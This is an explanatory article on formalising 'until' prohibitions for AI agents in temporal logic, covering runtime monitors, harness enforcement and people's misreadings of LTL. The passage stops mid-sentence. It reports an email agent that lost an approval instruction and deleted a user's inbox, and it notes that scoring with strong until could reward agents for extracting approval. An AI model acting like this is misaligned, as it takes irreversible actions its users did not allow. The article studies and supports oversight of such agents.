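# Prohibitions on AI agents that last until a condition is met

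## What a temporary prohibition consists of

A temporary prohibition forbids an action until some condition holds. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to go through an inbox and suggest which emails to delete, but to delete none until the user approves. Such rules long predate AI and are common in traffic law. The Texas *Transportation Code*, for instance, forbids a driver who is being overtaken from accelerating until the other car has completely passed.

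The agents that receive such instructions today mostly run on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) settles on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is a function outside the model, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a message. The model writes a request to use a tool, and surrounding software called the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the loop as running until the agent finishes the task or needs to check in with a person. The timing of an action can matter as much as which action the agent chooses, because an agent that calls the delete tool one turn too early has already deleted something.

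### Trigger, forbidden action and release condition

The email instruction has three parts. The trigger (c) is the event that starts the prohibition, here the user giving the instruction. The forbidden action (a) is deleting an email. The release condition (r), which ends the prohibition, is the user's approval. People tend to overlook the trigger when a rule takes effect as soon as someone states it, but many rules take effect only after a later event. For example, the Texas rule about accelerating applies to a driver only once another car begins to pass.

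Naming the parts of a temporary prohibition exposes gaps in its wording. For example, a ban on deleting emails until approval is given may leave unclear whether moving a message to the trash folder counts as deleting it, or whether approval of the ten emails on the agent's list covers an eleventh that arrives a minute later. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same difficulty in a travel manual that forbids an agent to book anything until it has checked the distance. The paper's software checks an agent's tool calls against such manuals and tracks whether the prohibition has been lifted separately for each pair of cities, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

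A temporary prohibition also needs someone or something to settle that r holds. For the email rule, the user does this by giving approval. Even if the agent has excellent grounds for expecting approval and every message on its list is junk, r stays false until the user gives it, because the rule depends on r itself rather than on the agent's belief about r.

### Neighbouring rules

A temporary prohibition differs from a permanent ban, which has no release condition. Anthropic's permission settings for Claude users illustrate the difference. "Always allow" imposes no ban, "needs approval" bans an action until the user approves it, and "block" bans it with no release unless the user changes the setting. For example, a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

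"Delete them by Friday" also links an action to a later event, but it requires the agent to act before that event, so the agent breaks the rule by not acting. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), which defines obligations through the violations that follow from neglecting them, places the violation at the moment the deadline arrives if the act has not happened. An agent violates a temporary prohibition at the moment it acts, and can no longer violate it once r arrives.

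Deadlines and prohibitions also differ in what it takes to comply. An agent that must delete something by Friday can comply with one deletion on Thursday, but no single moment of restraint satisfies a prohibition. *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) concludes from this that one cannot rewrite a prohibition as an obligation to refrain. Legal theory usually does rewrite it that way, and *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) equates a prohibition of A with an obligation of not-A. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) separates achievement obligations, which one performance can fulfil, from maintenance obligations, whose content must hold at every instant while they are in force. The 2021 paper's objection holds for achievement obligations, since an agent could fulfil one by leaving the inbox alone for a minute.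 It does not hold for maintenance obligations, and a temporary prohibition is a maintenance obligation that ends at r.

Some bans expire at a set time. The 2021 framework gives two examples: Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its distribution, and a person with a positive Covid-19 test may not leave the house for 15 days. Like the email rule, both have a trigger, a forbidden action and an end. But the email rule ends with approval, which may never come. A set period ends whatever anyone decides, and an agent with a working clock needs no judgement to know that it is over.

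The last rule that resembles a temporary prohibition is a duty to act once the condition holds, as in "delete them as soon as I approve". The original instruction contains no such duty. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* treats a permission as just the absence of any obligation or prohibition to the contrary. When the user approves, the prohibition ends and the agent is free to delete but not required to, so an agent that does nothing after approval has still complied.

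Lifting a prohibition on an action does not by itself require the agent to take that action. Anand and colleagues point out that their booking rules would allow an agent to check the distance and then stop, and some agents in their experiments never booked anything. They therefore write the duty to book as a separate requirement. Ordinary speech blurs the two, because a user who replies "yes, go ahead and delete them" both lifts the prohibition and makes a new request, while a user who replies "fine by me" may only have lifted it.

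### Traces and temporal operators

Temporal logic makes these differences exact. Computer scientists most often use the version called linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. Hans Kamp introduced its "until" operator in his 1968 doctoral dissertation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999). LTL describes computations that never end, but an agent's run ends, so work on agents often uses a variant for finite runs that De Giacomo and Vardi published in 2013.

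The logic starts from propositions, statements that are true or false at each step. A trace is the record of one run. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines a finite trace as a sequence of sets, where each set contains the propositions true at that step and leaves out the false ones. For the email agent, let c be "the user gives the instruction", a "the agent deletes an email" and r "the user approves". Here is a run in six steps, with the first numbered 1:

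| Step | What happens | True propositions | Would deleting at this step be a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user gives the instruction | {c} | Yes |
| 2 | The agent reads the inbox | { } | Yes |
| 3 | The agent sends a list of emails it would delete | { } | Yes |
| 4 | The user asks why one of them is on the list | { } | Yes |
| 5 | The user approves the list | {r} | No |
| 6 | The agent deletes the emails on the list | {a} | No |

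Steps 2, 3 and 4 are logically identical, although a lot happens in them. A person or program has to decide that the user's question at step 4 does not count as an r. Anand and colleagues use an LLM for this labelling, so even a rule written in exact notation can depend on how a model interprets a message.

Four operators then say how propositions relate across steps. The symbol ¬ means "not", and φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

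- **G φ** ("always") is true at a step if φ holds there and at every later step. G ¬a is false at step 1, because of the deletion at step 6.
- **F φ** ("eventually") is true if φ holds at that step or at some later one. F r is true at steps 1 to 5 and false at step 6, when the approval already lies in the past.
- **X φ** ("next") is true if φ holds at the following step. X r is true at step 4 and nowhere else.
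- **φ U ψ** ("until") is true if ψ holds at that step or a later one, and φ holds at every step before ψ does.

Step 6 is the last step of the run, so a convention must decide whether "next" formulas are true there. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) makes every "next" formula false at the last step. *LeanLTL* (2025) calls that operator "strong next" and also defines a "weak next", whose formulas are always true at the last step.

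The prohibition is ¬a U r, "no deletion until approval". Since r holds at step 5, the formula is true at step 1 if a is false at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. It does not restrict deletions at step 5 or later. If the agent had deleted an email at step 4 instead, ¬a U r would be false at step 1 despite the approval at step 5, because the deletion would fall between the instruction and the approval.

An equivalence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows how the rule works from one step to the next:

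φ U ψ ↔ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))

Here ∨ is "or" and ∧ is "and". With ¬a for φ and r for ψ, at each step either the user approves, which makes the formula true and leaves no further requirement, or the agent refrains from deleting and the whole formula carries over unchanged to the next step. On the email trace, the formula carries over from step 1 to step 5 and ends there. Deletion is permitted at step 6 only in the sense that no part of the rule remains to forbid or require it.

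Adding the trigger gives the full rule, G(c → (¬a U r)), where → means "if … then". Under this rule, whenever the user gives the instruction, no deletion happens until approval. The encyclopedia's example of an LTL specification contains the same pattern. In it, a messaging system must not mark a message "sent" until an acknowledgment comes back, so c is sending the message, a is marking it "sent", and r is the acknowledgment coming back. Computer scientists usually include the present step in "until", as the definition above does. Philosophers mostly use a stricter "until" that ignores the present step, which would leave step 1 of the email trace unregulated.

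*Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of ready-made formulas, lists this kind of rule as "P is false after Q until R". In the letters used above, its formula is G((c ∧ ¬r) → (¬a W r)). W means "weak until" and, unlike U, doesn't require that approval ever come. The added ¬r only makes explicit that nothing is forbidden if the condition is already true at the trigger.

The neighbouring rules give different results for the same run. Suppose all six steps take place on a Wednesday, and let d be "Friday has come" and m be "Monday has come", so both are false throughout.

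| Instruction | Formula, checked at step 1 | Result on the email trace |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete anything | G ¬a | Breach at step 6 |
| Delete nothing until I approve | G(c → (¬a U r)) | Kept |
| Once I approve, delete something | G(r → F a) | Kept, by the deletion at step 6 |
| Delete something by Friday | ¬d U a | Kept, by the deletion at step 6 |
| Delete nothing before Monday | ¬a U m | Breach at step 6 |

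Cut the run off after step 5 and the duty to delete after approval fails, while the temporary prohibition still holds.

### A rule that waits on a fact

A driverless car stopped behind a school bus is under a prohibition of the same form. Texas law requires a driver approaching a school bus that has stopped for students, with its visual signal operating, to stop before reaching it. The driver then "may not proceed until" the bus moves off, the bus driver signals the car to go ahead, or the visual signal is no longer on. The trigger c is approaching such a bus, the prohibited action a is driving on past it, and the condition r is r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃, which is true as soon as any of the three events has occurred. The law also narrows the trigger by exempting drivers on a separate roadway. It imposes a duty to stop and prohibits proceeding, but it adds no duty to proceed afterwards. The NTSB's *Automated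 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin in which a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the stop arms were still out.

The end of the email prohibition depends on a person's decision, whereas the end of the bus prohibition depends on a fact about the world, apart from the case where the bus driver waves. A user who says "approved" has thereby given approval, so the email agent needs to recognise the answer and know that it came from the right person. The car has to detect whether the red lights are still flashing, which they may be even if someone says they are off, and a truck or low sun may block its cameras.

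### Why the rules arrive as sentences

People rarely give an agent a formula. Users type instructions into the conversation where they describe the task, and companies supply manuals they wrote for human staff. Anthropic gives the example of a harness that instructs Claude never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. This is a temporary prohibition even though it doesn't contain the word "until", and it probably begins again with each new expense claim. Ordinary language lets people with no training in logic direct an agent, but the model then has to work out what c, a and r are.

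Translating the sentences into a formal language beforehand is possible but unreliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations preserved the original meaning. These figures are weak evidence of how often a short "until" rule would be mistranslated, because the translations were into a language for planning problems rather than LTL, and the survey gives its lowest grade of certainty to seven of its nine main claims. Anand and colleagues have one LLM translate a manual into LTL and another generate sample runs to test the result, and they revise the formulas until the two agree. They note that agreement is some evidence of a faithful translation but not proof.

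An agent can also lose the sentence that states the prohibition. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told her email agent "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent lost this instruction when its software condensed a long conversation history, and then deleted her inbox.

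## What "until" means in temporal logic

The formula ¬a U r is stricter than the user's instruction, which only forbade deleting before approval. The formula is false if the agent deletes too early, but it is also false if approval never comes, even if the agent keeps waiting. Two related operators, weak until (W) and release (R), do not require approval to come. On most runs, all three operators give the same result. They can differ when the user never answers, and when approval and deletion fall in the same step.

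### Strong until, weak until and release

Strong until, φ U ψ, needs ψ to hold now or later and φ to hold at every step before that. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021), a theoretical paper, gives the usual definitions of the other two operators in terms of this one:

φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ

φ R ψ = ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ)

For the email rule, weak until gives ¬a W r = (¬a U r) ∨ G ¬a. Either approval comes with no deletion before it, or no deletion ever happens. Release puts the condition first, so the rule becomes r R ¬a, which by definition equals ¬(¬r U a). The part in brackets describes a breach, which is a deletion with no approval at any earlier step, and the whole formula is true when no breach occurs.

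Strong until is weak until plus a promise that the condition arrives:

¬a U r = (¬a W r) ∧ F r

The left side implies the right because ¬a U r is one of the two ways to satisfy ¬a W r, and it requires a step where r holds. For the other direction, suppose ¬a W r and F r are both true. If ¬a W r is true because ¬a U r is, the proof is done. Otherwise, ¬a W r is true because no deletion ever happens. F r guarantees a step with an approval, and no deletion comes before that step, so ¬a U r is true.

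Here are the three formulas, checked at step 1, on the email trace and on three variations of it:

| Run | Trace | ¬a U r | ¬a W r | r R ¬a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at step 5, deletion at step 6 | {c} { } { } { } {r} {a} | True | True | True |
| The user never answers and the agent waits | {c} { } { } { } { } { } | False | True | True |
| Approval and deletion both at step 5 | {c} { } { } { } {a, r} | True | True | False |
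| Deletion at step 4, approval at step 5 | {c} { } { } {a} {r} | False | False | False |

In the second run, the user gives the instruction and then, say, goes on holiday for two weeks. The agent has done exactly what it was told, yet ¬a U r is false. An evaluation that used this formula would count the run as a failure. Training on the score would be worse, because the agent would be rewarded for getting approval out of the user as well as for waiting. That use is realistic, since *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a rule language for tool-using agents whose compliance score also serves as a training reward.

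Anand and colleagues use weak until for the travel manual's ban on booking before a distance check, so bookings stay forbidden for the whole interaction if the check never occurs. A separate rule requires the agent to complete a booking. Together, the two rules imply strong until, because if a booking must happen and none may come before the check, the check must happen too. Requiring the check seems reasonable there because the agent can run it itself, whereas only the user can approve the deletions.

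### Approval and deletion in the same step

Whether a and r can coincide depends on how the software divides a run into steps. If a log has one entry for each turn of the conversation, the user's "yes" and the agent's deletion may share an entry, as in the third run of the table. Weak until allows this because it only rules out deletions at steps before the approval. Release forbids it, because r R ¬a is equivalent to ¬a W (r ∧ ¬a), which extends the ban to the step of the approval.

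The logic does not order events within a step. If the agent deletes the emails, the user writes "fine, go ahead" three seconds later, and the log records both in one step as {a, r}, then ¬a W r is true even though the agent acted too soon. The formula r R ¬a prevents this by forbidding a in the same step as r, so the agent must wait one step after every approval.

The delay is often trivial. Suppose a driverless car behind a school bus checks the lights ten times a second, and each check is a step. A car that starts moving in the first step with the lights off satisfies ¬a W r but breaks r R ¬a, so the stricter rule makes it wait another tenth of a second. Recording only one event per step removes the problem. In the traces that Anand and colleagues use, each step holds a single tool call, so a distance check and a booking never occur in the same step and the two formulas agree.

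### Safety and liveness

The formula ¬a U r requires that no deletion happen before approval and that approval eventually come. A log can show the exact step at which an early deletion broke the first requirement, but it can't show that the second has been broken, because approval could still come at the next step.

Computer scientists call the two kinds of requirement safety and liveness. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking programs while they run, defines a safety property as one for which every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines a liveness property as one that no finite beginning can refute.

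The weak form is a safety property. Suppose ¬a W r is false on some trace. The trace must contain a deletion, since otherwise G ¬a would be true. Call the step of the first deletion k. No approval came at step k or earlier, because no deletion would have preceded it and ¬a U r would be true. So steps 1 to k contain a deletion with no approval before it or at the same step, and no later step can change that.

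The strong form is not a safety property. If the silent user's run continues forever without approval, it violates ¬a U r, but any finite part of it could still be extended to satisfy the formula by an approval at the next step. F r is a liveness property because an approval can still follow any finite run. The equation ¬a U r = (¬a W r) ∧ F r so splits strong until into a safety part and a liveness part. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every property of infinite traces can be split this way, and Amjad and colleagues give a new proof, which they checked with the proof assistant Isabelle.

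Bollig classifies formulas of the form p U r as "co-safety", which means that every trace satisfying one has a finite beginning that proves it does. With weak until, every breach of ¬a W r shows within a finite beginning of the trace, but compliance may not. If the user never answers and the agent waits forever, the agent keeps the rule, but nobody can be certain of that at any step.

These results extend to more complicated conditions. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) proves that a weak until is a safety property whenever both of its parts are, which covers the school bus rule with its three alternative release conditions. We can also identify some safety properties from their syntax, without reasoning about traces. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) states that a formula is a safety property if its negations apply only to single propositions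 and it contains no U. The formula r R ¬a passes this test as written, and ¬a W r passes once rewritten as r R (r ∨ ¬a).

For an agent's instructions, the split separates the requirements software can guarantee from those it can't. A harness can prevent every violation of ¬a W r by refusing a tool call, but it can't make a user answer. Elkoussy and Perez's software therefore waits until the run is over to score any rule that requires something to happen eventually.

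If the requirement applies to every instruction a user gives, it becomes G(c → F r), and on an endless trace even postponing the verdict doesn't help. Amjad and colleagues show that no finite observation can settle the truth of a formula of this shape, which requires every request to receive an acknowledgment. So ¬a W r is the better translation of "delete nothing until I approve". Anyone who also wants the approval to come should write F r separately, as a requirement on the user.

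### Checking backwards from the action

The proof that weak until is a safety property rests on a simple fact: ¬a W r fails exactly when some deletion has no approval at its own step or before. Put positively, whenever a happens, r has already happened or happens now. With P for "at this step or an earlier one", the formula is

G(a → P r)

Bollig uses a formula of the same shape in an exercise on monitoring. The formula is true on the same traces as ¬a W r, as long as the trace starts at the trigger, c. If the record goes further back, an approval the user gave last week for another list would count as r, so the software has to ignore everything before c. The backward version of r R ¬a is the same but without "or happens now".

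The two versions are equivalent, but the backward one is much handier for software that must decide at the moment of acting. Suppose the agent asks to delete an email at step 4 of the email trace. The definition of ¬a W r refers to later steps, which don't exist yet. To apply G(a → P r), the harness only has to check whether steps 1 to 4 contain an approval. They don't, so it refuses the call. The harness doesn't need to keep the trace, only a single yes-or-no value, "approved so far".

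*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system called Agent-C, whose Before rules let an agent call one tool only if it has already called another. A rule can compare the two calls, for example to require that an email being deleted was on the approved list. It can't refer to the results of future calls, because Agent-C doesn't have them when it checks the rule. Since Before requires a strictly earlier call, it corresponds to r R ¬a rather than ¬a W r.

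Agent-C also has a rule type called Seq, which requires both calls to happen, one after the other. A Before rule requires the earlier call only if the later one happens, so an agent that never deletes anything satisfies it.

AgentLTL decides in a similar way. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far, checks the extended trace, and runs the call only if no enforceable rule is definitively broken.

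### A monitor with three states

A monitor for ¬a W r needs three states: waiting, released and violated. It starts in the waiting state, reads the trace one step at a time from the trigger onwards, and moves as follows:

| State before the step | What the step contains | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Neither a nor r | Waiting |
| Waiting | r, with or without a | Released |
| Waiting | a without r | Violated |
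| Released | Anything | Released |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

A diagram of this monitor has a circle marked "waiting", with a loop back to itself and two arrows leading out, one to "released" and one to "violated". No arrow leads out of either of those. For r R ¬a, the only change is that a step containing both a and r leads from waiting to violated. On the email trace, the monitor is waiting after steps 1 to 4 and released after step 5, and it stays released after the deletion at step 6.

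The three states fall out of the formula itself. Weak until obeys the same step-by-step equivalence as strong until:

¬a W r ↔ r ∨ (¬a ∧ X(¬a W r))

Each step either settles the rule as true or false, or passes it on unchanged to the next step. Amjad and colleagues prove that this technique, called formula progression, gives the correct verdict on every finite beginning of a trace, provided that the software detects when the remaining formula has become trivially true or false. The remaining formula is the whole rule in the waiting state and is trivially true in the released state.

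The verdict is "true" in the released state and "false" in the violated one. While the monitor is waiting, the verdict is "?", which Amjad and colleagues treat as the absence of a truth value, not as a third one. An agent that has waited four days has not yet conclusively kept the rule, since it could still delete something on the fifth. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) illustrates this with an until formula. If only the left-hand side has held so far, the run is inconclusive, but the next step may settle it either way.

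The strong form, ¬a U r, has exactly the same monitor as the weak form, ¬a W r. During a run, the two always get the same verdict, because an approval satisfies both, a deletion before approval violates both, and both stay undecided until one of these happens. The verdicts differ only if the run ends while the monitor is still waiting, when the weak rule counts as kept and the strong one as broken. People who score agents' logs therefore need to know whether a log is complete or was cut off, which the monitor's state doesn't show.

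A verdict of "true" or "false" is final. Bollig proves this for monitors in general, and *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls the states that carry such verdicts trap states. If the agent deletes an email too early and then restores it from the trash, the rule stays broken. Release is also permanent. Suppose the user approves ten emails at step 5, the agent deletes them at step 6, and it empties the rest of the inbox at step 7. The monitor stays in the released state with the verdict "true". A message saying "stop, I've changed my mind" would not bring the ban back under ¬a W r. A user who meant "ask me each time" needs a different rule, one that comes back into force.

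### How people misread "until"

Dantas and colleagues call temporal logic the dominant specification language in the verification of LLM agents, so it matters that people understand its formulas. The available studies suggest that many don't. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues ran four rounds of questions on LTL for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). They got the idea at a research talk on robot planning, where two of them noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL that nobody else seemed to spot.

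The first round used 90 students on a logic course at a US university to find productive questions. Later rounds put those questions to 57 students on the next year's course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. For each question, people had to judge whether a given trace satisfied a formula, translate a formula into English, or translate English into a formula. The students answered 19 questions each and the researchers nine, drawn at random from the same pool.

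Two of the errors concern "until". "Weak U" means treating U as if it were W, for example by accepting a trace on which the second part never comes true. "Exclusive U" means believing that the first part must become false when the second becomes true. In the table, each cell gives the number of Weak U errors, then the number of Exclusive U errors, then the total number of answers:

| Group | Judging traces | Formula to English | English to formula |
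|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 29, 9, of 513 | 26, 15, of 285 | 2, 0, of 285 |
| 29 researchers | 2, 1, of 116 | 2, 1, of 87 | 0, 0, of 58 |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 9, 1, of 99 | 6, 5, of 55 | 0, 0, of 55 |

Most of those questions did not involve "until", so dividing by the totals would understate the problem. The paper reports Weak U in half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11. These figures appear in its discussion of translating formulas into English, but they match its counts for judging traces.

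For a temporary prohibition, writing the strong form, ¬a U r, instead of the intended weak form, ¬a W r, is the less dangerous mistake. It causes false alarms about agents that are still waiting, but no early deletion will be missed, because every trace that satisfies the strong form also satisfies the weak one.

Exclusive U is an odder misreading, in which the first part of the formula must become false when the second becomes true. In ¬a U r, the first part is "no deletion", so the agent would have to delete something in the same step as the approval. This turns the end of the ban into an order to act, and a person who reads it this way may see no need to write a separate duty to delete. English probably encourages the misreading, as two examples from Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *Eventually, Understanding*, suggest. A robot that won't leave its dock until its battery is full need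 not leave once it is. But if a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination, most people assume that the motor then stops, which LTL's "until" does not imply.

Both errors are nearly absent from the last column, but translating English into formulas still went worst overall, with 47% of the answers wrong in both student groups and 28% among the researchers. Greenman and colleagues say that the answers gave them little confidence in people's use of U, since many misuses fell under other headings. A common one was to put "always" inside the left-hand side. For the email rule, that would give (G ¬a) U r, which looks like "always no deletion, until approval" but bans deletion permanently unless approval is there from the start, because G ¬a at step 1 rules out deletions for the rest of the run. Even right answers can hide a misunderstanding. The formula (¬a U r) ∧ F r is correct, but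 the redundant F r suggests that the person who wrote it takes U for the weak version.

The follow-up paper, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, covers five sets of answers. Three came from people who knew LTL and were answering questions about finite traces. Two of these groups were students from successive years of a UK course, with 22 in one year and 18 in the next. The third was 24 respondents from a research symposium on the subject, and may have included attendees' colleagues. These three groups gave 7 wrong answers that showed Weak U and 6 that showed Exclusive U, with 3 of each from the symposium group. The other two sets came from a US course on embedded systems, where 31 students answered before their lecture on LTL and 24 after it. Their answers showed 26 cases of Weak U and 17 of Exclusive U. The questionnaires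 before and after the lecture differed, so we can't tell from these results whether it helped.

These samples show that the errors exist and recur. The errors appeared in three university courses, in the US and the UK, and among researchers, and what students said while thinking aloud makes it hard to explain Weak U as a slip in writing the answer down. The samples don't support an estimate of how common the errors are among people who write rules for agents. Most respondents were students, the students in the first study all had the same instructor, and the follow-up counts answers rather than people. Nobody had a verification tool or a real system to think about. A tool might catch some mistakes, but not those where the person misunderstands the formula and the system in the same way.

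Prasad and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require people to read formulas. When an LLM suggests several translations of a sentence, their software finds traces that some candidates allow and others forbid, then asks the person whether each trace should be allowed. In a trial with people who knew essentially no LTL, the median number of traces to classify ranged from 8 to 13 across three tasks. Choosing among ¬a U r, ¬a W r and r R ¬a would take two traces, one where the user never answers and one where approval and deletion happen in the same step.

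## Prohibitions that start, end and return

Under ¬a W r, a single approval ends the ban for good, but many instructions need a ban that comes back. A user may want the agent to ask before every clean-up of the inbox, and a driver has to stop for every school bus, not just the first one of the day. The full rule with its trigger covers these cases, once weak until replaces strong until:

G(c → (¬a W r))

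A new ban starts at every step where c holds. On the trace {c} {r} {a} {c} {a}, the agent may delete at step 3, but its deletion at step 5 is a breach because no approval followed the second instruction. The three-state monitor therefore needs an arrow from "released" back to "waiting". The verdict in the released state also changes from "true" to "?", because the agent could still break a later ban.

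The formula is too strict if c stays true for a long time. Suppose c is "the user is on holiday", which holds at every step for two weeks, and the user approves some deletions at step 5. At step 6 the user is still on holiday, so a new copy of the ban starts, and the approval at step 5 doesn't lift it. The agent could delete only in a step when an approval arrives. The trigger should be "the holiday begins", which is true for a single step.

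### A monitor with one flag

Research on norms, or rules for groups of software agents, has a compact notation for these bans. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) define a conditional prohibition by a trigger, a forbidden state and an ending condition, which can be written as (c, a, r). They call r the "deadline", although it can be any state and may never occur.

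One example is a ring road where cars may not exceed 60 mph between positions 1 and 3. The ban starts when a car is at position 1, forbids driving at 70 or 80 mph at position 2, and ends at position 3. The limit can also be written as an obligation to drive at 60 mph at position 2 before reaching position 3. A car doing 70 at position 2 breaks the prohibition there, but breaks the obligation only when it reaches position 3. Software meant to prevent a breach therefore needs the prohibition, because the obligation isn't broken until after the car has sped.

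The monitoring algorithm keeps a single yes/no flag, which records whether the ban is in force. The flag starts at "no", and the algorithm does the following at each step:

1. If c is true, set the flag to "yes".
2. If the flag is "yes", a is true and r is false, report a breach and stop.
3. Otherwise, if r is true, set the flag to "no".

Here it is on a trace with two instructions and one approval:

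| Step | True propositions | Flag when checking for a breach | Result | Flag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {c} | Yes | No breach | Yes |
| 2 | { } | Yes | No breach | Yes |
| 3 | {r} | Yes | No breach | No |
| 4 | {a} | No | No breach | No |
| 5 | {c} | Yes | No breach | Yes |
| 6 | {a} | Yes | Breach | The algorithm has stopped |

The algorithm reports a breach on exactly the traces where G(c → (¬a W r)) is false. Both conditions hold exactly when a deletion occurs at the same step as a trigger or later, with no approval from the trigger's step through the deletion's. The monitor must detect c, a and r reliably, which the rest of the paper does not assume.

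Part 2 of the algorithm checks that r is false, so a deletion in the same step as the approval passes. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, define a breach differently. For them, the release must fall strictly between the trigger and the forbidden state. The definitions disagree on this trace:

{c} { } {a, r}

The 2014 algorithm detects no breach, but under the 2021 definition, one occurs at step 3. The three researchers who wrote the 2014 paper also wrote the 2021 paper, with three others, so even the same researchers don't always mean the same thing by a conditional prohibition.

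The definitions also give different results for {c, r} { } {a}, where the approval arrives with the trigger. This could happen if a user writes "yes, delete those ten, but from now on ask me first". The 2014 algorithm raises and lowers the flag within step 1, so the new ban ends before it has any effect. Under the 2021 definition, the ban stays in force but also covers the ten emails the user has just approved. To handle both parts of the message correctly, the rule has to specify which emails an approval covers.

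### Permission for one action

"Ask me each time" calls for single-use permission, where each deletion uses up the approval and brings the ban back. On a trace that starts at the trigger, the formula is:

(¬a W r) ∧ G(a → X(¬a W r))

The left-hand part is the original ban. The rest starts a new ban one step after each deletion. X has to be the weak "next"; otherwise, a deletion at the last step of a run would count as a breach.

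A triple (c, a, r) can't express single-use permission. Repeating every step of the trace {c} {r} {a} gives {c} {c} {r} {r} {a} {a}. The one-flag algorithm gives the same verdict on both traces, because repeating steps never creates a stretch from trigger to deletion without an approval. But single-use permission must allow the short trace and reject the long one, which has two deletions in a row. Alechina and colleagues repeat steps in the same way to prove that conditional norms are less expressive than temporal logic with past operators. A software monitor needs only a small change to enforce single-use permission, because it can raise the flag again after each permitted deletion.

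Under this formula, approvals don't accumulate. If the user says "yes" twice and the agent then deletes two emails, the second deletion is a breach. A user who meant to approve both deletions needs a rule that counts approvals or distinguishes between them.

### Permission that the user can withdraw

Let w be "the user withdraws the approval". Each deletion now needs an approval with no withdrawal since. Temporal logic has an operator for this, S ("since"), which is the mirror image of "until". The formula φ S ψ is true at a step if ψ held at that step or an earlier one, and φ has held at every step after that. The rule becomes:

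G(a → (¬w S r))

A withdrawal starts the prohibition just as a trigger does, so the rule can also be written as G((c ∨ w) → (¬a W r)). The two formulas agree on every trace if the user gives the instruction once, at the start. The one-flag algorithm therefore handles withdrawal unchanged, with c ∨ w as its trigger. If approval and withdrawal occur in the same step, approval takes precedence in both formulas. Replacing r with r ∧ ¬w gives withdrawal precedence, which is safer.

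Here are the one-off ban and the two new rules on four short traces:

| Trace | One-off ban | Single-use permission | Permission that the user can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c} {r} {a} {a} | Kept | Breach at step 4 | Kept |
| {c} {r} {w} {a} | Kept | Kept | Breach at step 4 |
| {c} {r} {w} {r} {a} | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| {c} {r} {r} {a} {a} | Kept | Breach at step 5 | Kept |

The single-use rule misses the withdrawal on {c} {r} {w} {a}, so a user who wants both protections has to combine the formulas.

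A withdrawal also takes time to reach the agent. *EPTL* (Weber, Bieniusa and Poetzsch-Heffter, 2017) studies access rights in systems that keep copies of their data on many servers. It uses weak until to forbid an operation until someone grants the right to it, and the ban returns when someone revokes the right. Because news of an event reaches other servers late, events have no single order, and one counts as earlier than another only if it could have influenced the other. The paper's definitions imply that an operation on a server that hasn't yet received the revocation is not a breach. A new grant undoes the revocation only if whoever issued it could already have known of the revocation. For an email agent, this would excuse deletions made before the user's "stop" arrived, but not later ones.

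One flag isn't enough when agents can pass permissions to each other. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an organisation and two agents. The organisation has authorised agent 1, which has authorised agent 2 to export data. The organisation may also have authorised agent 2 directly. Each agent's current permissions are the same in both cases. But if the organisation withdraws its grant to agent 1, agent 2 must stop exporting data unless it has the direct grant. A monitor that records only who may do what can't distinguish the two cases.

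Choi and colleagues prove how many states an exact monitor needs. For one permission and N agents below the organisation, it needs 2^N + 1 states if nobody can withdraw a grant. If a withdrawal removes only the grant it names, the number rises to 2^(N²) + 1. With ten agents, the monitor needs roughly 10 bits of memory in the first case and 100 in the second, both trivial amounts for a database.

This may be hard for a language model, though. The same paper tests models on pairs of histories that have the same current permissions but need opposite decisions after the same withdrawal. Four open-weight models that saw only a 256-token extract of the events each got both answers right on at most 2 of 16 pairs. When they also received the correct current decision from a trusted source, they each got 15 or 16 pairs right. The extract can leave out the decisive grant, so the low scores don't show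 that the models reason badly about permissions. The results still suggest that ordinary software should keep the record and give the model the current decision.

### Permission for one message

Approval to delete message 17 should not release message 18. The propositions a and r can't express this, because they only record that the agent deleted something and the user approved something. The rule needs a variable m for the message, and the formula must hold for every m:

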